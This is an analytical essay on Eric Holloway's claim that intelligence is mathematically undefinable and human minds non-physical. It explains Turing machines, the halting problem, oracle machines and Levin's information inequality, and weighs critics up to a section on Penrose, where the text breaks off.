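# The claim that intelligence is mathematically undefinable and that human intelligence must be non-physical

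## The argument and the ideas it relies on

In the essay *We Need a Better Test for True AI Intelligence* (Mind Matters, May 2019), the computer engineer Eric Holloway argued that intelligence has no mathematical definition, that humans do something no computer can, and that human intelligence is therefore not physical. Philosophers have long debated whether a mind could be a machine, and people who deny it have often appealed to consciousness or free will. Holloway appeals instead to the theory of computation, a branch of mathematics that grew out of proofs in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can answer certain exactly stated questions.

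Holloway has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Baylor University, served as a captain in the US Air Force, and is a senior fellow of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. Mind Matters, a news and comment site, belongs to the Discovery Institute, an American organisation best known for promoting intelligent design (the view that a designing mind explains some features of living things better than unguided evolution does). The affiliation has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

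### Seven steps

Holloway begins with two tests that others had proposed. A process passes the Turing test if a person who talks freely with it cannot tell it from a human being. It passes the Lovelace test if an examiner who fully understands how it works still finds its output unexpected. He objects that a process can pass either test without being intelligent. Nobody can predict how a fair coin will land, yet the coin is not intelligent, and a program may get through a conversation because the questioner failed to ask the right questions. The tests can only rule intelligence out. Eliza, a 1960s program that played a psychotherapist, fails both because its patterns become noticeable after a while and a programmer who has read the source code can predict its replies.

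Holloway does not number what follows, but it divides into seven steps.

1. Tests of intelligence, like tests of randomness, can only rule things out.
2. Randomness has no mathematical definition, and neither does intelligence.
3. A positive test is possible all the same: rank a process by the languages it can recognise.
4. Human beings recognise human language, and no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do so.
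5. Human beings are therefore at least oracle machines, which are Turing machines with access to answers from outside.
6. A Turing machine can copy every physical machine.
7. So human intelligence is not physical, and no machine can match it.

Holloway supports the half of step 2 about randomness much better than the half about intelligence. For randomness, he cites the theorem that no program computes Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. He cites nothing for intelligence and writes only that the case is similar. He recognizes that two things without a definition might turn out to be the same thing, and he responds with a thought experiment about two sealed boxes with screens. One shows noise, and the other gives sensible replies to whatever one asks. An observer who knows nothing about their insides can still tell that they work differently.

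In step 3, "recognising" a language means telling correctly formed text from incorrectly formed text. Holloway's example is a proofreader who corrects a technical manuscript without understanding it. Computer scientists rank kinds of machine by the languages they can recognise, with Turing machines at the top. Holloway adds oracle machines above them and assigns human intelligence to that level. Unlike the older tests, this recognition test would prove something about whatever passed it.

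In support of step 4, Holloway says that grammar checkers such as Microsoft Word's cannot cope with even modestly complex sentences, that some language-processing tasks become exponentially harder as they grow, and that recognising a language in general requires solving the halting problem, which no computer can do. Only the last point could show that the task is impossible, since the other two are evidence of difficulty. He claims only "very high confidence" in this step, but states the conclusion he draws from it as a certainty.

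If a Turing machine can copy whatever a physical machine does (step 6), and no Turing machine can copy what people do with language (step 4), then what people do with language is not the work of a physical machine. This inference is valid, so a critic must reject step 4 or step 6, or point to something physical that is not a "machine" in Holloway's sense.

Steps 1 and 2 are not premises of the essay's conclusion, step 7, which follows from steps 4 and 6 alone. Proving steps 1 and 2 would not help establish it. They explain why Holloway looked for a new test, and they give the essay its subtitle.

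The claim that intelligence is mathematically undefinable and the claim that human intelligence is non-physical are independent, because either could be true while the other is false. A physical thing can lack an exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* quotes a handwritten passage in which Alan Turing remarked that people understand the word "vegetable" well enough until someone asks about rhubarb, coal, fossilised trees or the lettuce he had for lunch. He was explaining why the phrase "systematic method" was too loose for mathematics. Vegetables are physical even though the word has no exact boundary. In the opposite case, a non-physical being could have just one ability, telling which computer programs eventually stop, and one line of mathematics would define that ability exactly. Holloway's own test comes close to this second case, because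 by step 5 he has given human intelligence a place in a mathematical ranking, which is a good part of a definition.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

Steps 4 to 6 all depend on what a Turing machine can and cannot do. The machine, which Turing described in a paper of 1936, is an idealisation and nobody needs to build one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* sets it out, it has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape of squares, each of which holds one symbol. At any moment the machine scans one square. Its state and the scanned symbol together fix everything it does next. The program is a finite list of rules of the form

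δ(q, s) = (s′, d, q′),

which means: in state q, scanning symbol s, print s′, move one square in direction d (left or right), and go to state q′. On reaching a special state the machine halts.

A machine needs only two rules to fill a blank tape with 010101… forever. In state A, it prints 0, moves right and switches to state B. In state B, it prints 1, moves right and switches to state A. Addition takes more rules. If a row of n + 1 ones represents the number n, then 3 is 1111 and 4 is 11111. To add them, the machine starts with the two rows separated by a single 0. It erases the leftmost 1, changes the 0 between the rows to a 1, and then erases the leftmost remaining 1. This leaves eight ones, which represent 7.

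More elaborate Turing machines, such as those with extra tapes, a two-dimensional tape or a choice of several moves at each step, may save time, but they compute the same functions. Turing also showed how to code the rules of any machine as a number, and he designed a universal machine that reads this number from its tape and then behaves as the coded machine would. An ordinary computer is similar in that it runs whatever software its owner installs.

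A function is *computable* if some Turing machine finds its value for every input in finite time. A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if some Turing machine answers it correctly for every input. Usage varies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) lists "decidable", "solvable" and "recursive" as common synonyms for "computable". Neither definition limits how much time or tape the machine can use, so if no Turing machine can solve a problem, no computer with limited memory can either. Holloway mentions that real computers have limited memory and correctly says that this does not affect his analysis.

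The *halting problem* is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. No Turing machine can answer it correctly for every program and input. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual short proof.

Suppose that some program H does decide the question. Given any program p and any input x, H always finishes, and it answers "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if p runs for ever. A program is a finite string of symbols, so it can serve as input to another program, or to itself. Now write a new program q that contains H as a subroutine. On input p, q works as follows:

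- It uses H to find out whether p halts when p's own text is the input.
- If the answer is "yes", q goes into an endless loop.
- If the answer is "no", q halts at once.

When q runs on its own text, it halts if and only if H outputs "no", and H outputs "no" if and only if q does not halt on its own text. So q halts on its own text exactly when it does not, which is a contradiction. The rest of q is trivial to write, so H cannot exist.

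Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after a method of Georg Cantor's. It uses a table with all programs p₁, p₂, p₃… listed down the side and again along the top. The entry in row i and column j records whether pᵢ halts on pⱼ. Program q does the opposite of each entry on the diagonal, so it differs from p₁ in column 1, from p₂ in column 2 and so on. It therefore matches no row, which is a contradiction because every program has a row.

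The theorem excludes only a single program that gets every case right. For any finite list of programs, some Turing machine gives all the correct answers, if only because they are stored in a table. Many programs that never halt are also easy to identify. As Hamkins and Nenu point out, a program stuck in a repeating cycle is detectable because its tape, position and state eventually match an earlier configuration. The difficulty comes from programs that run for ever without repeating themselves. For example, a program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on for an even number that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. If there is no such number, the program goes on to larger and larger cases and never returns to an earlier configuration. So a person who works out that a particular program never stops, even a difficult one, has not yet done anything that no Turing machine can do.

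Hamkins and Nenu found neither the statement nor the proof of the theorem in Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit for it. The word "halt" does not occur in the paper, and Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. Turing did prove that no machine can decide whether a given program will ever print a given symbol. Since one can make any program print a special mark just before it halts, the two problems are nearly the same, and Hamkins and Nenu say that he "essentially" proved the result.

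### Undecidable is not undefinable

In step 2 Holloway uses a result about computing to support a claim about defining. The halting problem is a good example of how far apart these are. Consider the following definition:

K is the set of programs p for which there is a number n such that p, given its own text as input, halts within n steps.

Each program either belongs to K or does not, and a formula of ordinary arithmetic can express the condition for membership. But the program q in the proof above uses H only when a program is its own input, so the same proof shows that no program decides membership of K. The set is *definable*, meaning that a formal language can specify it exactly, but undecidable.

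K is *semi-decidable*, a weaker property than being decidable. This means that a Turing machine can confirm every "yes" but may run for ever on a "no". The machine simply runs p and answers "yes" if p halts. If p never halts, the machine never answers. The reverse question, whether a program runs for ever, is not semi-decidable. If a machine could confirm every case of running for ever, it could be run alongside p itself. Eventually either p would halt or the machine would confirm that p never will, so the two together would decide the halting problem, which is impossible.

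Turing's main example in 1936 was the problem of whether a given program prints digits forever, meaning that for every number n there is a stage at which it has printed at least n digits. Hamkins and Nenu explain that this problem is strictly harder than the halting problem, yet it can still be defined in one sentence.

| Question | Decidable? | Semi-decidable? | Definable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | yes | yes | yes |
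| Does this program halt? | no | yes | yes |
| Does this program run for ever? | no | no | yes |
| Does this program print infinitely many digits? | no | no | yes |

Whatever is decidable is also definable, because the program that decides it is an exact specification. Some definable things are not decidable, as three of the four rows show. Undefinable sets also exist. The language of arithmetic has only as many formulas as there are whole numbers, and Cantor proved that there are more sets of whole numbers than there are whole numbers. Most of those sets therefore have no formula in that language, though a richer language may have formulas for some of them. A claim that something is undefinable is therefore incomplete unless it names a language.

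Informal talk about definability also leads quickly to paradox. Jules Richard imagined a list of all the numbers that some English phrase defines, and then a new number that differs from the nth number on the list in its nth digit. The new number cannot be on the list, but this description defines it in English, so it should be. Hamkins and Nenu report the philosopher Peter Millican's argument that Turing found his 1936 result by experimenting with this paradox, replacing "definable in English" with "computable". With that exact term, the contradiction becomes a theorem that no machine can determine which programs belong on the list.

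Holloway calls randomness undefinable because a certain quantity is not computable. This shows only that no program can find the quantity, and he needs a further argument to show that no definition can state it. For intelligence, he has only the analogy with randomness, so he needs to show both that it is not computable and that this would make it undefinable.

### Oracle machines, the two Church–Turing theses and physicalism

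An *oracle machine* is a Turing machine that can also get answers to some fixed question from a source called an "oracle" and use them in its computation. The question may be one that no Turing machine can decide, such as the halting problem. Turing introduced the idea in 1939, and mathematicians use it to study what would be computable if answers to some other question were available. The definition doesn't specify how an oracle works, but Turing said it could not be a machine, which is why the online article *Alan Turing* describes oracle machines as only partially mechanical.

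Oracles differ in strength. An oracle for a decidable question adds nothing to what a Turing machine can compute. With an oracle for the halting problem, a machine can decide which ordinary programs stop, but by the same diagonal argument it cannot decide which machines with that oracle stop. Turing's question about whether a machine prints digits for ever is at this second level of difficulty. Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik proved independently in the 1950s that some undecidable questions are strictly easier than the halting problem. Holloway's phrase "at least as powerful as an oracle machine" is therefore less specific than it seems. Even if people did recognise a language that no Turing machine recognises, they might not be able to solve the halting problem.

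The name "Church–Turing thesis" covers two different claims, and Holloway's argument depends on the less familiar one. The *Church–Turing thesis* proper, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached separately in 1936, is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by an "effective" method. A method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, yields its result in finitely many steps, and can be carried out by a person with pencil and paper, without any insight or ingenuity. One example is testing a formula of simple logic by writing out its truth table. Because the thesis equates an informal idea with a formal one, Turing did not think it could be proved mathematically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the thesis, it implies nothing about the limits of machines in general, or of brains.

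The *physical Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical process can compute. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) calls a function "physically calculable" if some physical system, such as a box of helium or a register of electrons, produces its values by evolving according to physical law. In his terms, the thesis is that the physically calculable functions are exactly those that Turing machines compute. Neither Church nor Turing proposed this thesis, and the encyclopedia's entry recommends against naming it after them.

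Step 6 amounts to the physical thesis, although Holloway doesn't name it or argue for it. He states that Turing machines can copy all physical machines, which he later says include quantum computers. The ordinary thesis could not replace it, because that thesis covers only what can be done by following written rules without insight, and a brain may well do other things.

*Physicalism* is the view that everything, including minds, is physical or is fixed by what is physical. The definition includes "fixed by" because some physicalists do not identify a pain or a thought with any particular event in the brain. They hold only that two worlds alike in every physical respect would also be alike in every mental respect. Step 7 contradicts physicalism, and Fox describes the usual alternative as a sort of dualism, in which there are both physical and non-physical events. Physicalism by itself includes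 no claim about computation, so a physicalist who accepted step 4, that people do what no Turing machine can, could remain a physicalist by rejecting step 6.

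## The view that the mind is neither a computer nor a physical thing

Holloway's conclusion is much older than the theory of computation. In part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes wrote that if someone built a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey, nobody could tell it from a real monkey. He thought there would always be two ways to tell a machine in human shape from a real person.

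Descartes proposed two tests for telling a machine from a person, conversation and breadth of ability. He allowed that a machine could be made to utter words, and even words that fit what someone does to it, such as asking what you want when you touch it in one place or crying out that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. But he denied that it could arrange words in varied ways to answer the meaning of whatever anyone said in its presence, as even the dullest people can. On the second test, a machine might do several things better than any person but would still fail at others, which would show that it worked from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. Descartes argued that reason serves in every kind of situation, whereas a bodily organ needs a special arrangement for each action. He thought it "morally impossible" (so unlikely that one may disregard it) for a machine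 to contain enough arrangements to act in all the circumstances of life as reason enables people to act. He concluded that the rational soul could not arise from matter and that God must have created it separately.

Descartes observes a human ability, argues that mechanisms are too limited to produce it, and concludes that its source is non-physical. Holloway's steps 4, 6 and 7 follow the same pattern. Descartes's critics soon asked how a non-physical soul could move a body. His argument also assumes that a machine needs a separate arrangement of its parts for each action. Turing's universal machine doesn't, because it can carry out any program on its tape using one fixed set of rules. Anyone who defends Descartes's conclusion today needs a limit that also applies to programmable machines.

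The logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 theorem showed that there are limits to what any one formal system can prove, held this view. Hao Wang, who recorded their conversations in *A Logical Journey* (1996), reports that Gödel thought the brain probably works much like a digital computer, but did not conclude that the mind does too, because he did not think the mind was the brain. "The brain is a computing machine connected with a spirit", he told Wang. He considered the belief that no mind exists apart from matter a prejudice of the time, and he expected science to refute it, perhaps by showing that the brain has too few nerve cells to account for what minds observably do.

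Computationalists hold that thinking is a kind of computation. Gödel accepted that the brain works by computation, but he thought the mind does more, and his evidence came from mathematics. In *Forbidden Information*, Levin quotes a 1961 text in which Gödel observed that mathematicians repeatedly find new axioms that seem evident but do not follow from the old ones. Gödel thought no machine could imitate this.

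### Programmers as halting oracles

Holloway and the software developer Jonathan Bartlett look for their evidence in computer programming. In *Using Turing Oracles in Cognitive Models of Problem-Solving* (2014), Bartlett proposed modelling the human mind as a halting oracle, something that solves the halting problem. Holloway took up the idea in several essays, most fully in Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Possible! Really…?* He argues that to produce good software, programmers must reliably choose programs they know will halt. Many people have tried to automate programming, but nobody has done it completely. Holloway thinks both points are easy to explain if the mind is a halting oracle and hard to explain if it is a computer.

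Holloway also defends this way of arguing. Nobody can examine every possible algorithm, so believers in artificial intelligence can always suppose that some unknown one does what people do. He calls this an "algorithm of the gaps" and compares it to insisting that mathematicians keep looking for a positive whole number that solves 3 + x = 1. Subtracting 3 from both sides shows that no such number exists, and he thinks a theorem about the limits of computation could likewise show that no such algorithm exists. He is right that one can prove a negative without checking every case. But unlike the subtraction, the halting theorem doesn't settle the question by itself, because someone must also show that people can do what it rules out for machines.

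People cannot solve the halting problem for every program. For example, nobody knows whether a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will ever stop. Holloway accepts this limit. In Mind Matters' *Human Ingenuity vs. the Computer’s Halting Problem*, he recalls that as a student he first thought he could write a program to solve the problem by watching for repetition, and then thought he could solve it himself with enough care. He later realized that both ideas were wrong.

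His answer, in Mind Matters' *Human intelligence as a halting oracle*, is the *partial halting oracle*, which solves the halting problem for some programs but not others. He starts from the set of problems that a complete halting oracle solves, which is infinite and undecidable. The set stays infinite and undecidable if one problem is removed, and he says it may stay so even if infinitely many are. There is therefore room between Turing machines and complete oracles for something that fails on many programs but is still more than a machine.

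Holloway illustrates the benefit of a halting oracle with an imaginary product called Facegramizon. Instead of designing it, an inventor describes the result he wants and has a computer try every possible program until one produces it. Some programs never halt, so the computer may get stuck. Running all the programs in turn, a few steps each, avoids this but is very slow. A halting oracle would throw out the programs that never halt, and a partial oracle would throw out some. Holloway suggests that if people invent things much faster than a blind search could, an oracle may be the best explanation.

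Discarding the programs that never halt would still leave far too many to search. Every string of n bits has a program that prints it and halts, so at least 2ⁿ programs not much longer than n bits would remain. A complete halting oracle could do better, because an inventor could ask it whether a search through half of the programs would ever succeed, then a quarter, and so on. But the inventor could also settle famous conjectures by asking whether the search for a counterexample ever halts, and Holloway agrees that people cannot do this.

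### What partial success can show

Holloway's claim about removing problems from the set is correct if he removes only finitely many. If a program could decide the reduced set, a programmer could add a table of the missing answers and decide the original set, which is impossible.

Removing infinitely many entries from an undecidable table may or may not make it decidable, depending on which entries are removed. Consider a table that records whether each program halts. Adding a pointless instruction to a program doesn't change whether it halts. If we remove every program without such an instruction, the table is still undecidable, because each removed program has a padded copy in the table that halts only if the original does. If we instead remove every program containing a loop of any kind, infinitely many programs remain and all of them halt, so a machine that always answers "yes" is correct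 for every remaining program.

Holloway needs to show that no Turing machine could settle the halting problem for all the programs that people can. It is not enough that people settle it for infinitely many programs and fail on others, and programmers' success is no evidence for the stronger claim, since ordinary software also settles halting for many programs. In the 2000s, Microsoft researchers built a tool called Terminator that proved that parts of Windows device drivers always finish. Some programming languages for mathematical proof accept a function only if their software can verify that it halts. These tools are Turing machines, and like people, they fail on some programs.

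Choosing a program that halts is also much easier than judging whether an arbitrary program halts. Someone who wants a large number that is not prime can multiply two smaller numbers, without needing a way to test whether a given number is prime. Similarly, a programmer who repeats a step exactly a thousand times knows that the repetition will end. Programmers build mostly from patterns like this and test the result, yet they still release software that hangs. Habit and testing explain both their successes and their mistakes. A partial oracle that might fail on any program would not explain them, because it would be compatible with whatever programmers did.

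Holloway replies to doubts about detection that enough tests could make it as improbable as one likes that a mind is only an algorithm. But people can run only finitely many tests, so some Turing machine passes them all, and it needs surprisingly little stored information to do so. Levin mentions an observation by the mathematician Barzdin about programs of 20 bits, of which there are about a million. Anyone who knows which halting program takes longest can find out which programs halt by running them all side by side until that one stops. Any still running will run forever. That program's 20 bits are therefore enough to give a million correct answers. The method could take an absurdly long time, so if people answered such questions quickly, their speed would need explaining, but speed is a separate question from computability.

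Holloway grants that a program could reproduce everything a person observably does in a lifetime, because the record is finite and a program could print it. He calls such a program a "regurgence" and denies that it would be intelligent, any more than a video recording is. He expects an intelligent program to be shorter than what it produces, and some strings have no program shorter than themselves. He also suggests that the potential actions of a single mind might need a program too large for the universe to store. That would rule out a physical program, but he gives no estimate to show that the program would be that large.

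The failure to automate programming is even weaker evidence. Holloway wrote before language models could produce working programs, which they now do routinely. Even without these models, the inference would be doubtful. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, describes computability as a logical or mathematical notion, and a history of failed attempts does not prove logically or mathematically that a task is uncomputable.

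Holloway debated these ideas at length on Peaceful Science, a discussion site run by the computational biologist Joshua Swamidass. In the thread *Halting Oracles And Law of information Non Growth*, one objection was that falling back on partial oracles concedes the argument, because almost anything qualifies. "My dog is a partial halting Oracle", one participant wrote, because it runs harder for a ball thrown downhill, having worked out that a ball thrown uphill will stop. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Holloway's definition requires an undecidable set of problems, but his evidence doesn't distinguish programmers from the dog in that respect.

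Holloway had the stronger argument in another dispute. Swamidass cited Turing to argue that halting oracles are logically impossible. In *Eric Holloway: Wrap up Experiment on Mutual Information*, Holloway replied that Turing had shown only that no Turing machine is a halting oracle. To conclude that nothing could be one, a critic must assume that everything is a Turing machine, which is the claim in dispute. Holloway also has an answer for sceptics who construct a program that does the opposite of whatever a given person predicts. Even a machine with a halting oracle cannot always tell whether a program that uses the oracle will halt, so a person's failure to predict the program does not show that the person has no oracle.

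### The argument from creativity

Holloway's other argument relies on a theorem about information. Recall that K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Let K(x, y) be the length of the shortest program that prints both x and y. The *mutual algorithmic information* of the two strings is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

which is the number of bits saved by printing them together. If x records a thousand tosses of a coin, K(x) is almost certainly close to 1,000. If y is a copy of x, one program of about 1,000 bits prints both, so I(x : y) is about 1,000. If y records a thousand other tosses, printing both takes about 2,000 bits, and the mutual information is close to zero.

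The computer scientist Leonid Levin proved a limit on this quantity in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984). For every computable function f there is a constant c such that, for all x and y,

I(f(x) : y) ≤ I(x : y) + c.

The constant depends on the length of the program that computes f. Processing x with a given program can therefore add at most a fixed amount to the information x carries about y. Levin compares this to torturing an uninformed witness, which cannot give information about the crime. Adding random data doesn't help much either, since the chance of gaining k bits about y by luck shrinks roughly as 2⁻ᵏ.

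Holloway calls this the law of information non-growth. He says that no program can generate information that is not already in its code, discover mathematical truths beyond the code's limits, or invent devices that the code does not already imply. Human history is full of discoveries and inventions, and Holloway finds it hard to believe that all of them were implicit in people's brains or surroundings. He concludes that the mind must have some ability beyond both computation and chance. A halting oracle would provide such an ability, because it would make it possible to calculate K for any string and so overcome Levin's limit. Holloway says that a partial oracle would also be enough.

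A new theorem need not contain new algorithmic information. A short program can start from the axioms of arithmetic and apply the rules of logic in every possible order, printing each theorem it proves. It will eventually print every theorem that follows from those axioms, including those nobody has thought of yet. Levin's inequality holds throughout. The program and the number one million are enough to specify the millionth theorem on the list, so the theorem's complexity K is small however surprising it is. K does not depend on how long a program runs, and Levin remarks that he mostly ignores speed. Mathematics is difficult largely because proofs must be found in a limited time, and his inequality does not measure that difficulty. If the theorems the program prints count as "implicit in the code", then the theorems people prove are implicit in their axioms too, and human mathematicians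 have not exceeded the limit.

New axioms are a better example for Holloway's purpose, since they do not follow from the old ones, and this was the ability that Gödel thought no machine could imitate. But Levin uses his inequality to argue against Gödel. In *Forbidden Information* he proposes what he calls the Independence Postulate. If a sequence X has a mathematical definition of n bits, and one can locate a sequence Y in the physical world with k bits of instructions, then

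I(X : Y) < k + n + c

for some small constant c. Let Y be everything mathematicians have ever published and X the list of all truths of arithmetic. Both have short descriptions, so the postulate implies that the publications contain very little information about the list, by whatever means mathematicians chose their axioms. Levin does not claim to have proved the postulate, which he compares to Church's thesis, and Holloway could reject it. But then he would need evidence that human work contains a large amount of information about something uncomputable. The fact that people have invented a great many things is not such evidence, since the inventions might all have low complexity or draw on what people learned from the world.

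Programs can also learn from the world. A program that reads a thermometer every hour for a day collects information about the weather that was not in its code. This doesn't violate Levin's inequality, because the readings are part of the input x. Holloway leaves out the input when he restates the theorem as a limit on what is "written into the program". A person's input includes decades of experience and teaching, and a brain also carries the results of a long evolution.

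The last point explains why much of the debate was about evolution. If Levin's theorem prevented natural selection from putting information into genomes, it would be harder to explain how the brain acquired any. *Eric Holloway Needs Help Again*, a post on the evolution blog Panda's Thumb, complained that Holloway had never said how the theorem applies to selection. It also asked how a law about algorithmic information could refute simple calculations in population genetics that show well-adapted genotypes spreading. In *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway*, a Peaceful Science participant accepted that mutual information cannot grow in a complete deterministic system. But the complete system includes the DNA, the rest of the organism, the planet and the sun, so a limit on the total does not determine whether the information in one small part can rise.

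*The Law of Information Non Growth* by Swamidass states the law more simply than Levin does, saying that the information in a program's output is at most the information in the program plus that in its input. Swamidass added that the law applies only to a deterministic system that is completely known. That condition is too strict for Levin's theorem, which also covers random processes. Injecting randomness raises the complexity of a string, as Swamidass says, but it doesn't usually add information about a fixed target, which is what the theorem concerns.

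Swamidass's argument about measurement was stronger. He gave the example of a random-number program that produces a billion bits from an 11-digit seed. Someone who saw only the output would find no pattern and estimate its information at a billion bits, although the true figure is tiny. No program computes K, the length of the shortest description, so an observer who thinks that a mind has created information may have missed a short description. In *Halting Oracles And Law of information Non Growth*, he added that only perfect compression requires an oracle. Ordinary software can find a good description of the data, though not necessarily the shortest one.

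When Holloway and Swamidass tried to replace K with the output of real compression programs, both measures gave wrong results. A random string should share all its information with itself, but Holloway's measure detected none, even in strings of 10,000 bits. He estimated that it would start to work at around a trillion bits. Holloway showed that Swamidass's measure, which used Gzip, detected shared information between unrelated random strings. He conceded in that thread that measures one can calculate do not keep all the properties of algorithmic information. In *The EricMH Information Argument and Simulation*, he still held that evolution cannot increase algorithmic mutual information, but accepted that it might increase the approximate kind, and that the approximate kind might be the only one that matters. If so, the same applies to human inventions. Nobody can measure the kind of increase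 that would show a mind to be more than a machine, and machines may also produce the kind that people can measure.

### Whether any physical process has the form of a thought

The philosopher James Ross offered an argument for a non-physical mind that doesn't depend on any limit to computation. It would apply even if a Turing machine could do everything people do. In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), he argued as follows:

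1. Some human thinking has a determinate form: a person who adds is definitely adding and not doing something else.
2. No physical process has a determinate form in this sense.
3. So that thinking is not a physical process.

To support premise 2, Ross uses an example from Saul Kripke. An operation called "quus" gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. A calculator that has only been given numbers below 57 has behaved exactly as a quus machine would. Testing it on larger numbers doesn't settle which operation it performs, because one can define another operation that differs from addition only for even larger numbers. Every real machine wears out after finitely many calculations, so Ross thinks its physical features always fit several incompatible operations equally well. On his view, a machine counts as an adder only because of how people use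 it.

Edward Feser, who developed and defended the argument in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013), follows Ross in thinking it self-defeating to respond that people don't really add either, and only come close to it. They argue that a person must understand what adding is to deny that anyone ever adds. They also argue that if nobody's reasoning ever had a definite valid form, no argument would be valid, including the argument for that denial. In the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, both philosophers regard a human being as one thing with both bodily powers and a power of thought that is not bodily, rather than as a soul attached to a machine, as Descartes did.

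Peter Dillard replied in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) that Ross confuses what observers can find out with what is true. Observers may be unable to tell from a machine's past results whether it computes addition or quus, but there may still be a fact about which one it computes. One can develop this reply by looking inside the machine. A mechanical adder carries digits from column to column in the same way whatever the numbers are. A quus machine would need an extra part that checks whether a number has reached 57, and an engineer could look for it.

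Feser answers that the problem concerns the facts themselves. A machine jams, overflows and breaks, so its outputs would not match addition over all numbers. To say that it would add correctly if nothing went wrong, we must already have decided that its purpose is to add. This is a real difficulty for physical accounts of meaning. But people also make mistakes, tire and die, so their performance doesn't match addition over all numbers either. Ross therefore relies on the claim that thought has its form independently of anything a person does or would do. A physicalist can accept that people really add but hold that a brain's history and workings make this so. If that is right, premise 2 is false. It also remains unexplained how being non-physical would give a thought a determinate form.

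The philosopher Angus Menuge makes a related case in ID the Future's *Angus Menuge*, where he lists insight, "meta-insight" and free will among five powers of the soul that he thinks no material machine can have. In Holloway's dialogue *A Thought Experiment on the Mind, the Brain — and AI*, published by Mind Matters, one character notices that neural networks improved when engineers gave them backpropagation (a way of correcting errors throughout the network) and layers that build complex concepts from simple ones. He finds both features in human thought, as when pupils learn from correction, but neither in the brain, so he wonders whether the brain can produce thought. The comparison is loose, since correction by a teacher resembles backpropagation only in outline. A process can also have features that its physical parts lack. For example, a spreadsheet has rows and columns, but they are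 not laid out in the computer's chip.

### Winston Ewert's dissent

Not everyone in Holloway's circle thinks the mind can do more than any algorithm. Winston Ewert, a computer scientist and supporter of intelligent design, contributed a chapter to *Minding the Brain* (2023), a collection from the Discovery Institute's press. In the Mind Matters podcast interview *Dr. Winston Ewert*, he says he probably disagrees with many of the book's other contributors. He distinguishes conscious experience from problem-solving, which for him includes anything one can put as a question with an answer. He thinks problem-solving is the work of a very sophisticated algorithm, but he doubts that abstract computation could be conscious, any more than the quadratic formula is.

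Ewert starts from much the same facts as Holloway. Many problems can be restated as halting problems. For example, a conclusion follows from some premises if a program that searches every possible proof for one that works eventually stops. People solve some problems of this kind and not others, so Ewert calls people "partial halting detectors". But Turing's theorem implies that any algorithm for the halting problem will also succeed on some programs and fail on others, so he regards human limits as a sign that the mind is an algorithm. His example is the busy beaver game, in which players look for the largest number that a program of a given size can produce. People have found the answer for very small programs and then got stuck, as he would expect of an algorithm near its limit. He thinks his colleagues compare people with the best algorithms that exist today, when they should compare them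 with every algorithm that could exist. He points out that any halting detector can be improved by adding another pattern for it to recognise.

Ewert nevertheless reaches a conclusion that his colleagues welcome. In *Programmer*, an excerpt from the chapter, he claims that the only way to obtain an accurate partial halting detector is to use a more powerful one. From this he infers that people will never build an artificial intelligence equal to themselves, and that no machine will start a series of ever more intelligent machines. He also argues that evolution could not have produced the human mind, because natural selection is a very simple process. In his view, the mind must come from something with greater powers, and the series of sources must end in an intelligence that is not computational and can solve the halting problem.

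His remark about adding patterns makes the central claim hard to defend. Suppose that D is a halting detector that is never wrong but sometimes gives no verdict. As in the proof of the halting theorem, we can write a program q that does the opposite of D's verdict on it, or runs for ever if D gives none. Any verdict on q would be wrong, so D gives none, and q runs for ever. A copy of D with this fact added is as accurate as D and settles one more case. A short program can carry out this construction for any detector, so a machine can turn an accurate detector into a stronger one.

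If Ewert answered that D and the short program together already had the power of the improved version, then every machine would count as having the powers of whatever it could go on to build, and his principle would no longer rule out a series of machines that each do more than the one before. The construction adds only one case at a time, so it doesn't show that machines will overtake people, but it does show that the halting problem would not stop them. His argument about evolution has the further weakness that selection, like the program with the thermometer, takes in information from its surroundings.

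In 2025 Pat Flynn, the host of the podcast, asked Ewert whether systems such as ChatGPT had changed his mind. According to Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind*, Ewert was impressed but said that they fit his prediction that artificial intelligence will keep improving without surpassing human intelligence. Any progress short of surpassing human intelligence would fit that prediction equally well. Ewert also contrasts his position with that of the physicist Roger Penrose, who used similar mathematics to conclude that human thought is not computational. Unlike Holloway, Ewert agrees with the computationalists that it is. He rejects step 4, and the non-physical intelligence in his account is the mind's creator.

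## The two views on which the mind is physical

Physicalists can avoid Holloway's conclusion by rejecting either step 6 or step 4. Roger Penrose accepts step 4, that people do what no Turing machine can, so he concludes that some physical processes do too. Computationalists accept step 6, that a Turing machine can copy anything physical, and conclude that it can copy people. Both positions are logically consistent, as is Holloway's, so the choice among the three depends on evidence.

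### Penrose's toy universe

Penrose devised an imaginary universe to show that exact laws could settle everything that will happen without a computer being able to work it out. It relies on the tiling problem, the problem of deciding whether copies of a given collection of shapes can cover an endless flat surface with no gaps or overlaps. *Roger Penrose* (2001), an interview in the mathematics magazine *Plus*, explains that no algorithm can do this correctly for every collection.

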